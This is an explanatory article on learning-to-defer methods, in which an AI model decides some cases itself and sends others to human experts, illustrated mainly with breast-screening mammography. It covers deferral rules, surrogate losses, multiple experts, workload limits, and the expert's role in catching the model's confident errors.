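# Learning to defer: AI systems that send only some cases to human experts

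## What it means to send only some cases to an expert

Learning to defer is a machine learning method in which a system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. The system learns from past cases whether it or the expert is more likely to be right on a given case. The method suits work where there are more cases than experts have time to review and mistakes have serious consequences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online payments, where thousands of purchases arrive every day and fraud analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of them. Most of the clinical evidence comes from medical imaging, especially breast screening.

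In CoDoC, a system that Google researchers built for medical images, a diagnostic model gives a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) a score between 0 (certain that there is no disease) and 1 (certain that there is). A second, much simpler model uses only that score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the diagnostic model's answer or send the case to a clinician. The part of a system that makes this decision is called the deferral rule. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, CoDoC accepts the diagnostic model's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends cases with scores in between to a clinician.

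Suppose the score is 0.02. The model keeps the case and calls it normal without a radiologist looking at the scan, and the woman hears nothing more until her next invitation. If the score is 0.97, the model also keeps the case but calls it abnormal, and she comes back for further tests. If the score is 0.4, the rule defers the case to a radiologist, whose answer stands. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) specify that a deferred image goes through the ordinary clinical workflow without the diagnostic AI, so the radiologist reads it without seeing the model's score.

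These three scores are invented, but the real bands come from data. For each past case, the developers need the model's score, the clinician's reading and the correct diagnosis, which comes from a biopsy or later follow-up. A few hundred cases are typically enough. The developers tested CoDoC only on stored records, so no patient's care has depended on it.

Below, a *kept case* is one that the model decides without an expert, a *cleared case* is a kept case that the model has called normal, and a *deferred case* is one that goes to an expert. Dividing cases this way can improve decisions because people and models tend to fail on different cases, which is called complementarity. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early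 fibrosis, the scarring that comes before cirrhosis.

### Some terms from breast screening

Screening programmes examine women who have no symptoms, and more than 99% of screening mammograms are cancer-free, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Radiologists therefore spend nearly all their screening hours on normal images. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus or arbitration step usually settles the examinations that one or both mark as positive. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes this process for the Norwegian programme.

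Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it passes. For standard double reading in MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. At those rates, in 10,000 screens with 50 cancers, a typical European proportion, the readers would find about 37 of the cancers, miss about 13, and call back roughly 150 healthy women.

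The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back for further tests. It varies widely with local practice and population. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews studies in which the rate without AI ranged from about 2% in MASAI to more than 13% at a centre in Munich.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, also count cancers found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Some of these tumours grew after the screen, but others were already visible on it. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, reproduce the scans of a 66-year-old woman whom the original readers did not recall.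 Four months later she felt a lump, which had nothing to do with cancer, but the new examination found a 6 mm invasive tumour at a spot for which an AI system would have recalled her. In this case AI would have caught a mistake by human readers, whereas most of what follows concerns humans catching mistakes by AI.

### Who looks at which scans

Arrangements for "AI-supported screening" differ in whether a person looks at every scan. Sossavi and colleagues sorted 13 studies, covering about a million screenings, by how each one used AI in reading the scans.

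In the most cautious arrangement, the expert reads every case with AI advice. The software marks suspicious areas and shows a score, but only the radiologist decides. Two studies worked this way. One in Córdoba, Spain, showed the marks to both radiologists who read each case, and an American one showed them to a single radiologist.

A different design lets the AI set how many experts read a case. In MASAI, software scored each examination from 1 to 10; one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. A radiologist still read every examination, but the lower-scoring ones got one reading instead of the two they would get under double reading.

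The third possibility, which includes learning to defer, is that the AI decides some cases with no expert at all. In some studies, the AI only clears scans. It marks every scan that scores below a cut-off as normal, and radiologists read the rest. In others, it also recalls the women with the highest scores without a radiologist's review. A Danish simulation did both on a 10-point scale. The AI cleared every scan under 5 and recalled every one above 9.989, and two radiologists read those in between. In the studies that used AI purely as a gatekeeper, between 20% and 70% of examinations had no human reader.

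Sossavi and colleagues describe another form, in which the AI replaces one of the two radiologists in double reading. The remaining radiologist still sees every scan, and in the most common version a second radiologist arbitrates when the first disagrees with the AI. If designs are grouped by who looks at each case, this one belongs with those that keep a person on every case.

This distinction is easy to miss. The same review uses "triage" for both MASAI's scheme, in which someone always reads the scan, and the schemes that clear some scans without a reader. It pools their results and finds cancer detection about level with double reading. That finding is useful to a programme manager weighing workload, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody reads a scan, because part of the pool comes from schemes where somebody always did. All the studies in the review that cleared scans without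 a reader were simulations on stored mammograms; trials with women attending screening came later.

Clearing cases by a cut-off also differs from learning to defer, and comes from an older idea. One Swedish simulation set its cut-off in advance so that about half of the examinations would skip the radiologists. Such a cut-off selects the scans with the lowest scores, regardless of how well a radiologist would have read them.

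### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The older idea is the reject option, which lets a model give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. It began with machines for reading print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow looked for the system that would make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate when reading characters corrupted by worn type and noisy devices. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best possible rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

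Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection some fixed amount *c*. If the model's most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the model should reject whenever 1 − *p* is at least *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example with *c* = 0.2, in which the model answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. Raising *c* narrows the range in which the model rejects. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that there is no reason to reject at *c* = 0.5, since the average penalty for a coin toss is no higher, while at *c* = 0 the model may as well reject everything.

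Chow's rule doesn't specify what *c* stands for. Cortes and colleagues suggest it could be the cost of extra medical tests, or of transferring a caller from an automated phone line to a customer representative. In both cases the problem passes to someone else, and the rule doesn't account for how well they solve it.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gave learning to defer its name and focused on the need to consider the expert's accuracy as well as the model's. Its example is a model for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would pass every such case to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at these cases, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer, and the model should keep them. For diseases that the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would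 suggest.

Mathematically, the change from rejection to deferral is small. The training objective for rejection applies the same penalty to every case passed on. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the decision-maker's actual loss on the case. They also proved that rejection is a special case of deferral in which the human's loss is identical on every case, as it would be for an infallible expert. Real experts' losses vary from case to case. If an expert is also biased, a less biased model should defer less often on the people whom the expert treats unfairly.

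The rule in its current form, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give it, is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the model's. With invented figures, and a rejection cost of 0.2 for Chow's rule, the two approaches can disagree on every case:

| | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Reject option | Learning to defer |
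|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpigmented melanoma | 60% | 50% | Passes it on | Keeps it |
| A disease the doctor knows well | 90% | 97% | Keeps it | Passes it on |

How a system estimates the doctor's column is a harder problem, and most of the technical literature is about it.

### The expert as a check

Hospitals and regulators usually want a human in the loop to protect against the machine's mistakes as well as to provide a second source of answers. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend treating AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report. If a system sends only some scans to a radiologist, she can't overrule its findings on the rest.

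The *checking role* is the expert's ability to notice and correct the model's errors, including errors on cases that the model would have kept. It consists of two tasks, which selective routing affects very differently.

One task is to decide hard cases well, and deferral is designed for this because the rule tries to send the expert only the cases she would decide better than the AI. She may not keep that advantage. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A rule that learned from the early-morning readings would overestimate the specificity of the late-morning ones.

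The other task is to catch errors the model makes with confidence, such as a cancer that it scores at 0.02. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) helps explain where such errors can come from by separating two reasons for a model to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Ambiguous cases often get middling scores, but a novel case may get a score near 0 or 1. A rule like CoDoC's, which receives only the score, cannot tell a strange scan at 0.02 from an ordinary one at 0.02. Madras and colleagues cite earlier work by Attenberg and others on how hard it is for a model to learn where it is unreliable, especially on rare cases, and on how people might audit such models.

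A radiologist who reads every scan has a chance to catch such an error, though she may miss it or trust the low score beside the image. Under selective routing, no radiologist reads the cases the model keeps, so that chance is lost. The consequences depend on the type of error. If the model wrongly recalls a healthy woman, follow-up tests reveal the mistake within weeks. If it wrongly clears a woman with cancer, she gets no follow-up tests, and the error surfaces only as an interval cancer, at the next screening round, or when someone reviews cleared scans.

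If the deferral rule is accurate, the model keeps only the cases on which the expert would have done no better, so leaving her out does not reduce accuracy on average when her job is to replace the model's answer. But when her job is to check that answer, leaving her out can let errors through, because she can be less accurate than the model overall and still spot some of the cases it gets wrong. The rule's accuracy is also hardest to confirm on the cases that no expert sees. This leaves open whether a system that gives experts only the cases where they outperform the model can improve the hard decisions and still have a way to find the model's confident mistakes.

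## How the deferral rule works and how it is learned

Developers judge the deferral rule together with the classifier, the part that produces the model's answers, by how often the final answer is wrong. This figure is the system loss: the model's errors on kept cases plus the expert's errors on deferred ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as

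L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here *x* is the case as the model receives it, *y* is the correct answer, *h*(*x*) is the model's answer and *m* is the expert's. The rule *r*(*x*) equals 0 when the model keeps the case and 1 when it defers. Each expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. A case therefore adds 1 to the total only if the model or expert that answered it was wrong.

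### The best possible rule

What the system does with one scan does not change its loss on another, so the smallest total comes from making the better choice on each scan separately. If the system keeps a scan, its best answer is the most probable one, and its chance of error is 1 minus that probability. If it defers, the chance of error is 1 minus the expert's chance of being right. Comparing the two gives the rule stated earlier, with the expert's chance of being right on the left and the model's on the right:

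defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x), taking the maximum over the possible answers k

An expert can beat even the best possible classifier based on *x*, because she may know things that are not in *x*, such as the patient's history. But the deferral rule uses only *x*, so it must treat two scans the same if the model can't distinguish them, even if the radiologist knows that one patient has found a lump.

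As an invented example, take 1,000 scans that need a yes-or-no answer. Most are clear, some are ambiguous and a few are hard.

| Type of scan | Number | Model gets right | Expert gets right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 792 (99%) | 768 (96%) | Keep |
| Ambiguous | 150 | 120 (80%) | 135 (90%) | Defer |
| Hard | 50 | 30 (60%) | 37.5 (75%) | Defer |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 940.5 | 964.5 right, 200 deferred |

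Working alone, the model and the expert are almost equally accurate. Dividing the scans between them gets 964.5 right, with the expert reading only a fifth of them. The system correctly reads 15 more ambiguous scans and 7.5 more hard ones than the model alone, and 24 more clear ones than the expert alone. Eight of the remaining 35.5 errors are on scans the model keeps, which no expert reads. The example assumes that the rule can distinguish the three types of scan, whereas a real rule has to estimate the model's and the expert's chances of being right from past cases.

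### Costs for readings and for different errors

Deferring a case takes up an expert's time even when she is right, so *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) adds a fixed penalty *c* for each case sent to her. The rule then defers only when her chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least *c*. The penalty is measured in errors, so *c* = 0.05 means that avoiding one error is worth sending 20 cases to the expert.

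In the example, the expert is more accurate than the model by 10 percentage points on ambiguous scans and 15 on hard ones. At any cost below 0.10, the system still defers all 200. Between 0.10 and 0.15, it defers only the 50 hard scans and gets 949.5 right. Above 0.15, it defers none, and the total falls to the 942 that the model gets right alone.

The loss described so far counts every error equally, which suits few medical tasks. If 0.5% of women have cancer, a model that labels every scan normal is 99.5% accurate but misses every cancer. Mozannar and Sontag's general version of the loss replaces the zeros and ones with penalties that developers choose, and the rule then compares expected penalties instead of chances of being right.

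Suppose a scan has a 2% chance of showing cancer, and that on scans like it a radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%. Calling the scan normal is right 98% of the time, while the radiologist is right about 95.6% of the time, so a rule that counts all errors equally leaves the scan to the model. If a missed cancer instead counts as much as 20 needless recalls, calling the scan normal has an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.40. The radiologist's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × 20 for missed cancers plus 0.98 × 0.04 for needless recalls, or about 0.14, so the rule defers. The number of low-scoring scans sent to a radiologist therefore depends on the weight people give to missed cancers, as well as on the accuracy of the model and the radiologist.

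### Why developers train on a substitute

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal settings in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss gives no such direction, because a tiny adjustment rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one and so usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. The best classifier also depends on which cases it will keep, and the best deferral rule depends on where the classifier fails.

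Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that learning a classifier and a deferral rule together is computationally hard, even when the answers are yes or no and the classifier and rule each draw one straight boundary through the data. For a classifier alone, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect boundary if one exists. But when some pair of boundaries for the classifier and rule makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are different, are the same.

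One way around this is to train the parts separately. Developers train a classifier on the correct answers, train another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer when the expert's predicted accuracy is higher than the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained this way cannot adapt to the expert. In their example, the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can separate answers only with a straight line. Training the classifier alone produces a line that doesn't separate the answers well in either group. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly.

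The same thing could happen with the 1,000 scans. Another model might get 796 of the 800 clear scans right but only half of the other 200. On its own it would score 896, far below the original model's 942. In a system that defers those 200 scans, the total would be 968.5, four more than the same system gets with the original model.

### The surrogate loss, term by term

To train both parts at once, developers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that should lead to the same decisions as the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag's network produces a score for each possible answer and one more score for deferring. For a yes-or-no scan that makes three scores, which a standard function called softmax turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. The loss on one training case is

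−log p(correct answer) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

−log *p* is zero when the share *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so the first term falls as the share of the correct answer rises. This term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, except that deferring now also gets a share of the total.

The second term applies only if the expert answered this case correctly, and it falls as the share for deferring rises. When the expert was wrong, training raises the share of the correct answer and lowers the share of everything else, including deferral. When the expert was right, training balances the two terms, because a larger share for deferring leaves less for the correct answer.

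Averaging over many similar cases shows why this works. Let *a* be the expert's chance of being right on them. Each possible answer then carries a weight equal to its probability, and deferring carries the weight *a*, so the weights add up to 1 + *a*. The average loss is smallest when the shares are in proportion to the weights:

p(answer k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + a)

p(defer) = a / (1 + a)

Both formulas have the same denominator, so deferring gets the largest share exactly when *a* is larger than the probability of every answer, which is the optimal rule. For an ambiguous scan, with the model at 80% and the expert at 90%, the shares are about 0.42 for the likelier answer, 0.11 for the other and 0.47 for deferring, so the scan goes to the expert. For a clear scan they are 0.505, 0.005 and 0.490, so the system uses the model's answer.

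A surrogate with this property is called consistent. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two possible answers, and it needs only one extra output on an existing network. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

A variant of the surrogate loss multiplies its first term by a number α whenever the expert was right. Setting α below 1 reduces the training effort spent on cases the expert can already handle. In 200 trials on synthetic data with linear models, α = 0 beat separate training by 6.39 percentage points on average, while α = 0.5 and α = 1 matched it. The surrogate is provably consistent only at α = 1, but with models this limited, giving up that guarantee produced better decisions.

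### Estimates above 100%

Choosing between the model and the expert only requires knowing which is more likely to be right, but a hospital that sets a cost per reading needs the actual probabilities. Rearranging the formula for deferral gives the expert's estimated accuracy as p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). At the exact minimum of the training loss, p(defer) never exceeds one half, so the estimate never exceeds 100%. But the softmax function does not enforce that limit in a trained network, and a p(defer) of 0.6 would give an estimated accuracy of 150%.

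In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) measured how often the network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100%. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The estimate was above 100% on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images.

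The replacement loss treats each possible answer as its own yes-or-no question and adds another about whether the expert will be right. Each question gets its own probability between 0 and 1, so the estimate of the expert's accuracy can no longer exceed 100%. The new loss is also consistent, and it improved calibration. When a calibrated system gives the expert a 70% chance of being right, she is right in about 70 cases out of 100. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.58% with the older loss, after capping its estimates at 100%, to 3.01% with the new one.

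The improvement also appeared on 10,015 images of skin lesions, again with a simulated expert. The drawback is that the classifier's probabilities for the different answers may no longer add up to 1.

### Missing the best pair

Consistency guarantees little when a model is too simple to represent the ideal rule. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues built synthetic data that some pair of straight boundaries handles without error, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

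They traced the problem to the first term of the 2020 loss, which penalises the classifier for a poor answer even on a case it defers to an expert who gets it right. Their own loss adds the two shares together before taking the logarithm:

−2 log( p(correct answer) + 1{m = y} · p(defer) )

Suppose the expert is right, and that deferring has a share of 0.98 and the correct answer has a share of 0.01. The 2020 loss is about 4.63, nearly all of it from the first term, while the new loss is 0.02. Training can reduce the new loss by raising either share, so the classifier is free to specialise. If the model class contains a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising this loss over unlimited data finds such a pair, a property called realizable consistency.

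The paper also gives an exact method for straight boundaries, an integer program that searches for the pair with the fewest errors on the training cases. On noisy synthetic data, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2% after training on 1,000 examples, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier loss 21.4%. The exact method becomes too slow on large datasets. The new loss made its large gains on data built to expose the fault, and on real data it was competitive with the best older methods but not clearly ahead.

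A classifier that specialises may become poor on the cases it defers, so its answers there are of little use if the expert is away or wants a second opinion. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing in some ordinary classifier training, which makes the model learn from every case but gives up the guarantee of finding a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule.

### Fitting the rule to a finished model

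Narasimhan and colleagues found a different fault that appears when each expert reading has a fixed cost. The cost makes the 2020 loss spread weight over every possible answer, including wrong ones. Suppose a case has 100 possible answers, the correct one has a probability of 0.9, its nearest rival has 0.1, and the expert is sure to be wrong. With a cost of 0.1, the two answers' ideal shares of the weight shrink to about 0.09 and 0.02. With limited data, a classifier can easily rank two such close answers in the wrong order, and in their tests the classifier grew less accurate as the cost rose. The one-vs-all loss had the same problem. With only two possible answers, the shares would be 0.83 and 0.17, so the problem is much smaller for yes-or-no scans.

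Their remedy is to train the classifier with the cost set to zero and add the cost afterwards. One version estimates the classifier's and the expert's chances of error, then defers when the classifier's chance is at least the expert's plus the cost, *c*. Changing the cost requires no retraining. The other version freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral score. On each training case, an error by the classifier pushes the score towards deferring, while an error by the expert, or the cost of asking her, pushes it towards leaving the case with the classifier.

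On standard image benchmarks, comparing the estimated chances of error worked slightly better than training the deferral score. Training the score worked better on synthetic data with a linear classifier, because such a simple model estimates probabilities badly. Both methods depend on the classifier they start from, and its errors carry over to the system.

Fitting the deferral rule after the model is trained is useful to a hospital that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it. Madras and colleagues had already done this in a simple form, by fitting two thresholds to an existing yes-or-no classifier and deferring the cases whose scores fell between them. CoDoC also works from a finished model's score.

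*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes an especially direct method for deferring from one model to another. Each case in a held-out set is scored +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. A small model then learns to predict that score. If the expert took the place of the second model on the 1,000 scans, the average scores would be −0.03 for clear scans, +0.10 for ambiguous ones and +0.15 for hard ones. These averages are the expert's advantage over the model on each type of scan, so the rule can compare them directly with the cost.

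The method works only as well as the available information predicts when the second model will be right. If the information predicts this poorly, the fitted rule may only defer the cases on which the first model is unsure, which is the older reject option. The same limit would apply to a radiologist whose mistakes follow no pattern visible in the image.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule picks the one most likely to be right on the case and defers to her if she is at least as likely to be right as the model. In principle, adding an expert cannot lower accuracy, since the rule need not defer to her. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends the softmax and one-vs-all losses to this setting and proves that the extensions are consistent.

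*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make the system worse in practice. The softmax loss has a term for every expert who was right, so the shares are divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example of the ambiguous scan, the two possible answers have shares of 0.42 and 0.11 with one expert at 90% accuracy, but 0.10 and 0.02 with eight such experts. The best decision is the same, but the classifier has a much smaller difference to learn from.

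Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with simulated experts who each knew a few breeds of dog. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the softmax system's error from 42.74% to 48.00% and the one-vs-all system's from 45.77% to 66.56%. The softmax system's error also rose with real human experts on MiceBone, another image dataset, from 15.17% with two experts to 16.72% with eight.

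The fix, PiCCE, keeps for each training case only the term for the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. On MiceBone, it cut the error with eight experts to 13.35%. On ImageNet, the error stayed near 42% or fell slightly as the number of experts grew.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, as a side effect, an expert who was right but did not have the highest score has her score pushed down. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and a rare specialist can drop out of use. In a synthetic test, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right. Their alternative chose the specialist with a probability of 0.994. It gives each expert a separate probability of being right and keeps an ordinary softmax over the possible answers for the classifier.

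On CIFAR-10 with eight simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped, this system was right on 91.8% of images, compared with 85.8% for PiCCE and 91.0% for a classifier with no experts. With 32 experts, the figures were 91.9%, 85.9% and 90.8%. It was the only method compared that beat the classifier alone at every number of experts, though by about one point or less.

The fix also weakens the case for joint training. In Montreuil and colleagues' loss, the term that trains the classifier does not depend on the experts' answers, so training does not make the classifier focus on the cases that experts get wrong. This matters less for a large network that can fit all the cases than for the linear models in Mozannar and Sontag's illustration.

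Other recent work looks at how to divide cases among experts. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) deals with systems in which a few experts are the best choice for most cases, which makes it hard to learn when to use the others. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does not train a deferral rule. Its model lists the answers that remain plausible for a case. If there is more than one, the system picks the expert who did best on past cases involving only those answers. This helps most when there are many possible answers. On a yes-or-no scan where both answers remain plausible, the system picks the expert with the best overall record.

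### What the training data must contain

Most of these methods learn from examples that each contain a case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. The correct answer has to come from a source other than that expert, because otherwise she would appear infallible and the rule would send her every case. For chest X-rays, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest taking the correct answer from the consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer from another radiologist. Madras and colleagues note that the expert answers need not all come from one person, since different people tend to make similar mistakes. However, a rule learned from pooled answers will not account for how the radiologist on duty differs from the group.

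| Approach | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Training model and rule together (Mozannar and Sontag; Verma and Nalisnick; Mozannar and colleagues) | The correct answer and the expert's answer for every training case |
| Fitting a rule to a fixed model (Narasimhan and colleagues) | A trained classifier, and both answers for the cases used to fit the rule |
| Training with several experts (Liu and colleagues; Montreuil and colleagues) | The correct answer and every expert's answer for each training case |
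| Choosing experts by their records (*No Need for Learning to Defer?*) | A record for each expert of past answers alongside the correct ones |

Expert answers are usually the scarcest part of the training data. Mozannar and Sontag trained a small model on the cases that the expert had labelled, to predict whether she would be wrong, and used its predictions for the remaining cases. This is easier than predicting which wrong answer she would give. They had a simulated annotator's answers for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and none for another 50,000. The system was right on 96.29% of test images when it was trained with these predictions, against 95.09% when they trained the classifier and the expert model separately. The annotator alone was right about 95.22% of the time, so separate training did no better than sending her every image.

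Another option is to choose which answers to collect. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) develops ways to pick the cases where an expert's answer would teach the system most. The number of answers needed also grows with the number of experts, because standard training requires every expert to answer every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each training case and choosing them as training proceeds.

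### Limits on the experts' workload

A hospital usually knows how many scans its radiologists can read, but has a less precise idea of how many errors a reading is worth. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues therefore cap the share of cases the system may defer. Verma and Nalisnick meet a cap by ranking cases by the expert's estimated advantage over the model and deferring from the top until they reach the limit. A cap is closely related to a penalty for each reading, since raising the penalty also removes the cases with the smallest advantage from the deferred group first.

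When an expert's time is limited, the model may keep cases that the expert would decide better. If the radiologist in the example has time for only 50 of the 1,000 scans, she should read the 50 hard ones, and the system gets 949.5 right. With time for 100, she can add 50 ambiguous scans, raising the total to 954.5. The remaining 100 ambiguous scans stay with the model, although she would decide them better.

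*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) combines workload limits with unequal costs for different errors. But a workload limit set in advance does not ensure that an expert is free when a case arrives. Montreuil and colleagues' method assumes that every expert remains available. Most of the methods above also assume that an expert's accuracy stays constant, though Mou and colleagues drop this assumption.

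*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that keeps learning while in use and whose experts can become overloaded. The system learns how accurate the experts are from their answers, which arrive late. It gets these answers only for the cases it defers, a gap in the data called selective feedback. In the example, it would continue to collect the radiologist's answers for the 200 deferred scans but get none for the 800 it handles itself. Its estimate that she is 96% accurate on clear scans would then be based entirely on readings from before the system came into use.

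## What the rule leaves unchecked in theory

The system loss does not depend on the expert's answer when the system keeps a case, so it is the same whether she would have caught the model's error or repeated it. In the example of 1,000 scans, the system keeps the 800 clear ones and gets 8 of them wrong. The loss would be the same with an expert who could spot all 8 errors as with one who could spot none, provided they did equally well on the 200 deferred scans. The expert could lower the loss on clear scans only if the system deferred them to her, but she is right on 96% of them and the model on 99%.

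### Catching errors with a less accurate expert

Suppose the expert reads the 800 clear scans anyway, without seeing the model's answers, and that her errors are independent of the model's. She is then no more likely to be wrong on the scans the model gets wrong than on the others.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 760.3 | 31.7 | 792 |
| Model wrong | 7.7 | 0.3 | 8 |

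With only two possible answers, she and the model disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on about 39 scans. She is right on about 8 of these and the model on about 32, so overruling the model every time they disagree would fix about 8 errors and add about 32. Sending the 39 scans to a third judge who is always correct would remove nearly all 8 errors and add none. An imperfect judge who settled more than about 80% of the disagreements correctly would still reduce errors. At 90%, the judge would fix about 7 errors and add about 3.

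A disagreement raises the chance that the model is wrong from 1% to about 20%, which justifies another look but not changing the answer. An expert who is less accurate than the model can still be a useful checker, because her usefulness depends on how often she is right when the model is wrong. *Auditing for Human Expertise*, a 2023 paper on testing whether experts add information, likewise argues that a forecaster may use information that no algorithm could extract from its data, even if she is much less accurate than the algorithm.

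Checking every clear scan takes about 109 readings, including the third judge's, to fix one error, while deferring ambiguous scans avoids one error for every 10 readings. Checking the clear scans is therefore inefficient if all errors count equally, but it can be worthwhile if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the model called all 800 scans normal, so that its 8 errors are missed cancers. If each missed cancer counts as much as 20 needless recalls, even overruling the model at every disagreement does more good than harm. A rule trained with those weights would already defer the clear scans.

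Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for this kind of expert knowledge in chest X-ray diagnosis. Their method groups cases that no model in a given class can usefully tell apart. If a physician's answers still correlate with the correct diagnosis within a group, she is contributing something those models lack. The physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgments could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. Their judgments also added a good deal on cases where several models agreed, although a deferral rule might well leave such cases to the AI because of that agreement.

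### Combining answers instead of choosing one

Learning to defer uses either the model's answer or the expert's, which can waste information even on deferred cases. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, each determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model has only one fact, such as a pattern in the patient's vital signs, and the expert has only the other, such as something in the patient's history. Each fact rules out two answers and leaves a guess between the other two, so the model and the expert are each right half the time. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, but anyone who knows both facts is always right.

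Their alternative, learning to ask, feeds the expert's information into a second model that also has the original data. The system asks her when the second model's expected advantage over the first is large enough, within a limit on how often it can ask. It can therefore consult an expert even when she would do worse on her own than the first model. However, it still has to predict from the original data which cases will benefit from her information. If the first model is confidently wrong about a case that looks ordinary, the case would probably stay with that model.

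Without a third judge, a hospital might settle disagreements by following whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can be less accurate than following the worst decision-maker, even when everyone's probabilities are calibrated. The same is true of any fixed method that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more decision-makers into a yes or no, unless it essentially always follows the same decision-maker.

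Calibration holds across all of a person's answers, but it may not hold on the ones where someone else disagrees. A calibrated expert who gives a diagnosis a 95% chance may be right much less often when the model predicts the opposite. The theorem makes an exception for complete certainty, since a calibrated expert who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. If the expert were certain about 3 of the model's 8 errors, and never certain when she was wrong, she could correct those 3 without a third judge.

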